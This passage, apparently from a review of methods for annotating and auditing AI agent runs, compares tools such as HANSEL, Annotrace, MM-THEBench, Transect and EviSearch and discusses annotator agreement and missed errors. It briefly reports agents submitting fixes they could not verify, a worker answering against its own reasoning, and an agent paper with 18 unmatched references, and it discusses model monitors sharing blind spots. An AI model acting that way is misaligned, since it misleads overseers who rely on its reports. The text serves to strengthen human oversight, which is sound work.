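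Participants' confidence rose much more clearly than their accuracy. When the agent was wrong, people using HANSEL still failed to find the right answer about a third of the time. Zhang and colleagues noticed that some participants checked only whether the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were correct.

In the tasks they completed correctly, people also turned to the full trajectory less often with HANSEL (five times in 46 tasks) than without it (33 times in 42 tasks). This is how HANSEL saves time, but it also means that few people would notice if the model left out a page.

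### The unit of annotation in Annotrace

HANSEL helps someone check a single answer. Researchers who label many runs must first divide each run into parts, and annotators can compare their labels only if they have divided the runs in the same way. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents a workbench that divides the runs automatically.

Agent software records runs in many formats. One format may store everything a worker agent did in a single block of text, while another stores each tool call separately. Annotrace has an adapter for each of six formats. The adapter turns a run into an ordered list of steps, places smaller steps inside larger ones, and records each step's kind and the agent responsible. If a step contains smaller steps, Annotrace offers only the smaller ones for labelling, so nobody labels the same work twice.

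The size of the unit that annotators label can determine whether they find an error. In one run on a HotpotQA question, a coordinating agent correctly answered "Bill McCutcheon" after checking with a worker whether McCutcheon was an actor. The worker reasoned that he was a software engineer, then replied "yes". An annotator who labelled only the reply could accept it, but one who labelled each cycle of thinking, acting and reading the result would see the contradiction. In this format, tags in the worker's text mark its thoughts, searches and results, and the adapter uses them to separate the cycles.

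An earlier project had divided 40 runs of this type into 235 cycles for annotation. The adapter found the same 235 cycles, so researchers can attach the old labels to them in Annotrace. The match concerns only where each cycle begins and ends. It doesn't test whether a new annotator would give the cycles the same labels, or whether the other five adapters divide runs sensibly.

What counts as a step also still depends on the log's format. For Who&When runs, the adapter treats each message as one step, so a message with three decisions gets one set of labels. A figure such as "10% of steps were wrong" therefore means something different for each format.

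### What 91% agreement between two models shows

In Annotrace, people write the questions that annotators answer about each step. A model can suggest a first draft after reading ten randomly chosen runs. When the stated goal was to find the step that caused a wrong answer, the model suggested asking whether each step was correct, with "yes", "no" and "irrelevant" as the options. The answers would show which steps were mistaken, but not which mistake caused the wrong answer, so a person would have to notice the problem and change the question.

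A model then answers each question before the person does. This takes three to five seconds per run and costs less than a cent per call. The person can keep or change each answer, and Annotrace records whether it came from the person or the model. Seeing the model's answer first could still influence the person, a risk that Fan and colleagues tested for in AgentProcessBench. Huang and colleagues don't report how often people accept wrong suggestions or how much time the suggestions save.

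They do report that two models labelling the same six runs agreed on 20 of 22 answers (91%), with a kappa of 0.82. With so few answers, the 95% interval for agreement would run from about 72% to 97%, even if the answers were independent. The agreement rate and kappa together imply that the models would agree about half the time by chance.

The models agreed well beyond this level, which suggests that they understood the questions similarly. Nobody compared their answers with a person's, so the agreement does not show that the answers were right. If each question has one correct answer, at least one model was wrong on each of the two questions where they disagreed. Both could also have been wrong on any of the 20 where they agreed.

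### Model annotators compared with people

In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared model annotators with each other and with people. They developed three levels of labels for agents' behaviour: 10 broad actions, 46 sub-actions and 120 fine categories. For example, a coding agent wrote that it could not run a server to test its fix and would submit the fix anyway. The first part gets the broad label "evaluating", the sub-action "evaluating without ground truth" and the fine category "recognize knowledge boundary".

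The table gives Cohen's kappa for each pairing. Where there is a range, it covers three models, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Level | Two models (523 passages) | A person and a model (36 passages) | Two people (90 passages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad action | 0.69–0.85 | 0.66–0.79 | 0.81 |
| Sub-action | 0.64–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.44 |
| Fine category | 0.59–0.76 | 0.27–0.33 | 0.27 |

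Agreement falls in every column as the labels become finer, but it falls much less between models than between people. On the fine categories, two people chose the same label for 30% of passages, and each model matched a person on 11 to 13 of 36 (31% to 36%).

On this evidence, a model agrees with a person about as well as another person does. That is a good reason to let models do most of the labelling for broad actions. But the people disagreed so often about fine categories that matching one of them doesn't show a label to be correct.

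The models' greater agreement with each other could mean that they apply the definitions more consistently than people do, or that similar training leads them to make the same mistakes. The comparison somewhat overstates their agreement because it covers only passages that all three models had independently picked out for labelling. The three columns also come from different passages, so small differences between them mean little.

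Annotators can improve their agreement with practice. In an earlier test on sentences from research papers, two of the researchers began with a kappa of 0.53 for broad actions. After about an hour and a half discussing unclear definitions, they labelled 20 new sentences and reached 0.87. These sentences were probably easier to label than real trajectories, but the test suggests that some disagreement comes from unclear definitions that annotators can fix.

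The fine labels are often the most useful for diagnosis, even though agreement on them is low. Gao and colleagues used them to find runs in which an agent recognised that it could not verify its work but submitted it anyway. This happened in 4 of 16 failed runs and 1 of 16 successful ones. With so few runs and such low agreement, the pattern doesn't establish why agents fail, but it is a reason to read those five runs.

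### Correcting a model's draft

People can also save time by correcting reasoning steps that a model has drafted. *MM-THEBench* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for 1,340 questions about images and videos. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the steps needed for each question, and people removed unnecessary steps, corrected wrong ones and added missing ones. The benchmark tests the reasoning that models write out before answering, so it doesn't cover tool use or whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

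The corrections took about 120 person-hours, or 5.4 minutes per question. Questions averaged 4.17 steps, so each step took about 77 seconds. Agentic-MME's annotators spent more than 10 hours per task, but they also wrote the questions and worked out the solutions. MM-THEBench took its questions and answers from existing benchmarks.

The quality checks were fairly loose. The researchers inspected 10% of each annotator's work. If fewer than 10% of the inspected items had faults, they corrected those items and accepted the rest unread. If 10% to 30% had faults, the annotator had to revise everything, and above 30% the researchers discarded the annotator's work. Gemini then turned the corrected steps into scoring rubrics. People inspected 10% of the rubrics and required only that fewer than 30% of those inspected be faulty. The paper does not report the fault rates they found.

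Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the models tested. Here are the results on image questions for the four models whose internal reasoning is hidden. The researchers asked these models to explain their answers step by step, and another model compared the explanations with the annotated steps.

| Model | Right answers | Annotated steps reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.9% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.3% | 70.2% |
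| o3 | 65.6% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.4% | 62.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered about as many questions correctly as GPT-5 but reproduced 11 percentage points more of the annotated steps. The smaller Gemini model came second on that measure despite having the lowest accuracy of the four models. People had corrected the draft annotations, but they probably still reflected Gemini's way of dividing up a problem.

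The researchers say they use Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores mainly to validate the annotations, not as evidence that it reasons better. The scores are also poor evidence that the annotations are valid, since a model should match its own draft well even if people failed to correct its mistakes. A better test would be to have people write the steps for some questions from scratch, then see whether Gemini keeps its lead.

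### Sorting long transcripts for experts

Correcting every step is impractical when a run lasts for days. *From Scores to Process Evidence*, the abstract of a keynote at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, describes a method for such runs called Automated Information Triage. Experts first define what the evaluation should establish, what counts as success, and which milestones and files matter. Programs and model judges then search the transcript and the agent's files, and give the experts a summary of the run, its key decision points, and links to the evidence.

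The abstract reports no results. It leaves open whether the signals are valid, whether they transfer to other tasks, and at what point helping a reviewer becomes automated judgement.

*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to a run of almost 13 million tokens, in which an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a machine-learning paper from a research brief. Programs extracted recorded events, such as messages from a human operator. Claude Opus 4.7 then sorted the main agent's 580 outputs into types of research activity. It labelled each output five times, and all five labels matched for 474 of them.

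The judge labelled only two outputs "hypothesising", but the agent may have had more ideas than this suggests. Each output gets only one main label, so the judge could miss an idea in a message that was mostly about debugging. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as weak evidence that the behaviour was absent. They also point out that consistent labels are not necessarily correct. Here, the agent and the judge were the same model, so the judge may have overlooked the agent's blind spots.

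Some leads do not depend on a model's judgement. Pilditch and colleagues searched three public registries for the 46 references in the agent's paper and found no match for 18 of them. For an unpublished human-written paper on the same problem, they found no match for 4 of 69. The search gives the reviewer 18 specific references to check in the agent's paper, though a missing entry doesn't prove that the agent invented the reference.

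### Errors that reviewers never see

All these tools direct people's attention, so people may miss whatever the tools overlook. *EviSearch* (2026) measures this for a different task, filling in tables with clinical trial results. Two agents extract the data, and the system uses their disagreements to choose which cells people should review.

| What people review | Share of cells | Accuracy afterwards |
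|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 91.7% |
| Randomly chosen cells | 15.6% | 93.0% |
| Cells chosen using disagreements | 15.6% | 95.2% |
| The same cells, plus those both agents left empty | 63.4% | 98.0% |

Disagreement between the two agents was a much better guide to errors than chance, but the cells where they disagreed contained only 40% of the errors. About a third of all errors were in cells that both agents had left empty. People had to review nearly two-thirds of the table to find those.

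Something similar could easily happen with trajectories. If an agent never checks a customer's identity, two model annotators may both miss this, and their agreement will make the run look safe. Using models from different companies may help, but Gao and colleagues compared three such models and found that they still agreed with each other far more than with people on fine-grained categories.

To catch errors the tool missed, people can read a random sample of the steps it left out, without first seeing its labels. If they read n steps and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate among the omitted steps is below about 3/n, or 3% for 100 steps. Zhang and colleagues' annotators took about a minute per step, so reading 100 would take less than two hours, plus the time needed to understand each run. For an agent that has taken 10,000 steps, however, a 3% error rate would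 still mean hundreds of missed errors. People also need to read some runs in full, because a sample of individual steps can't reliably reveal an action the agent should have taken but didn't.
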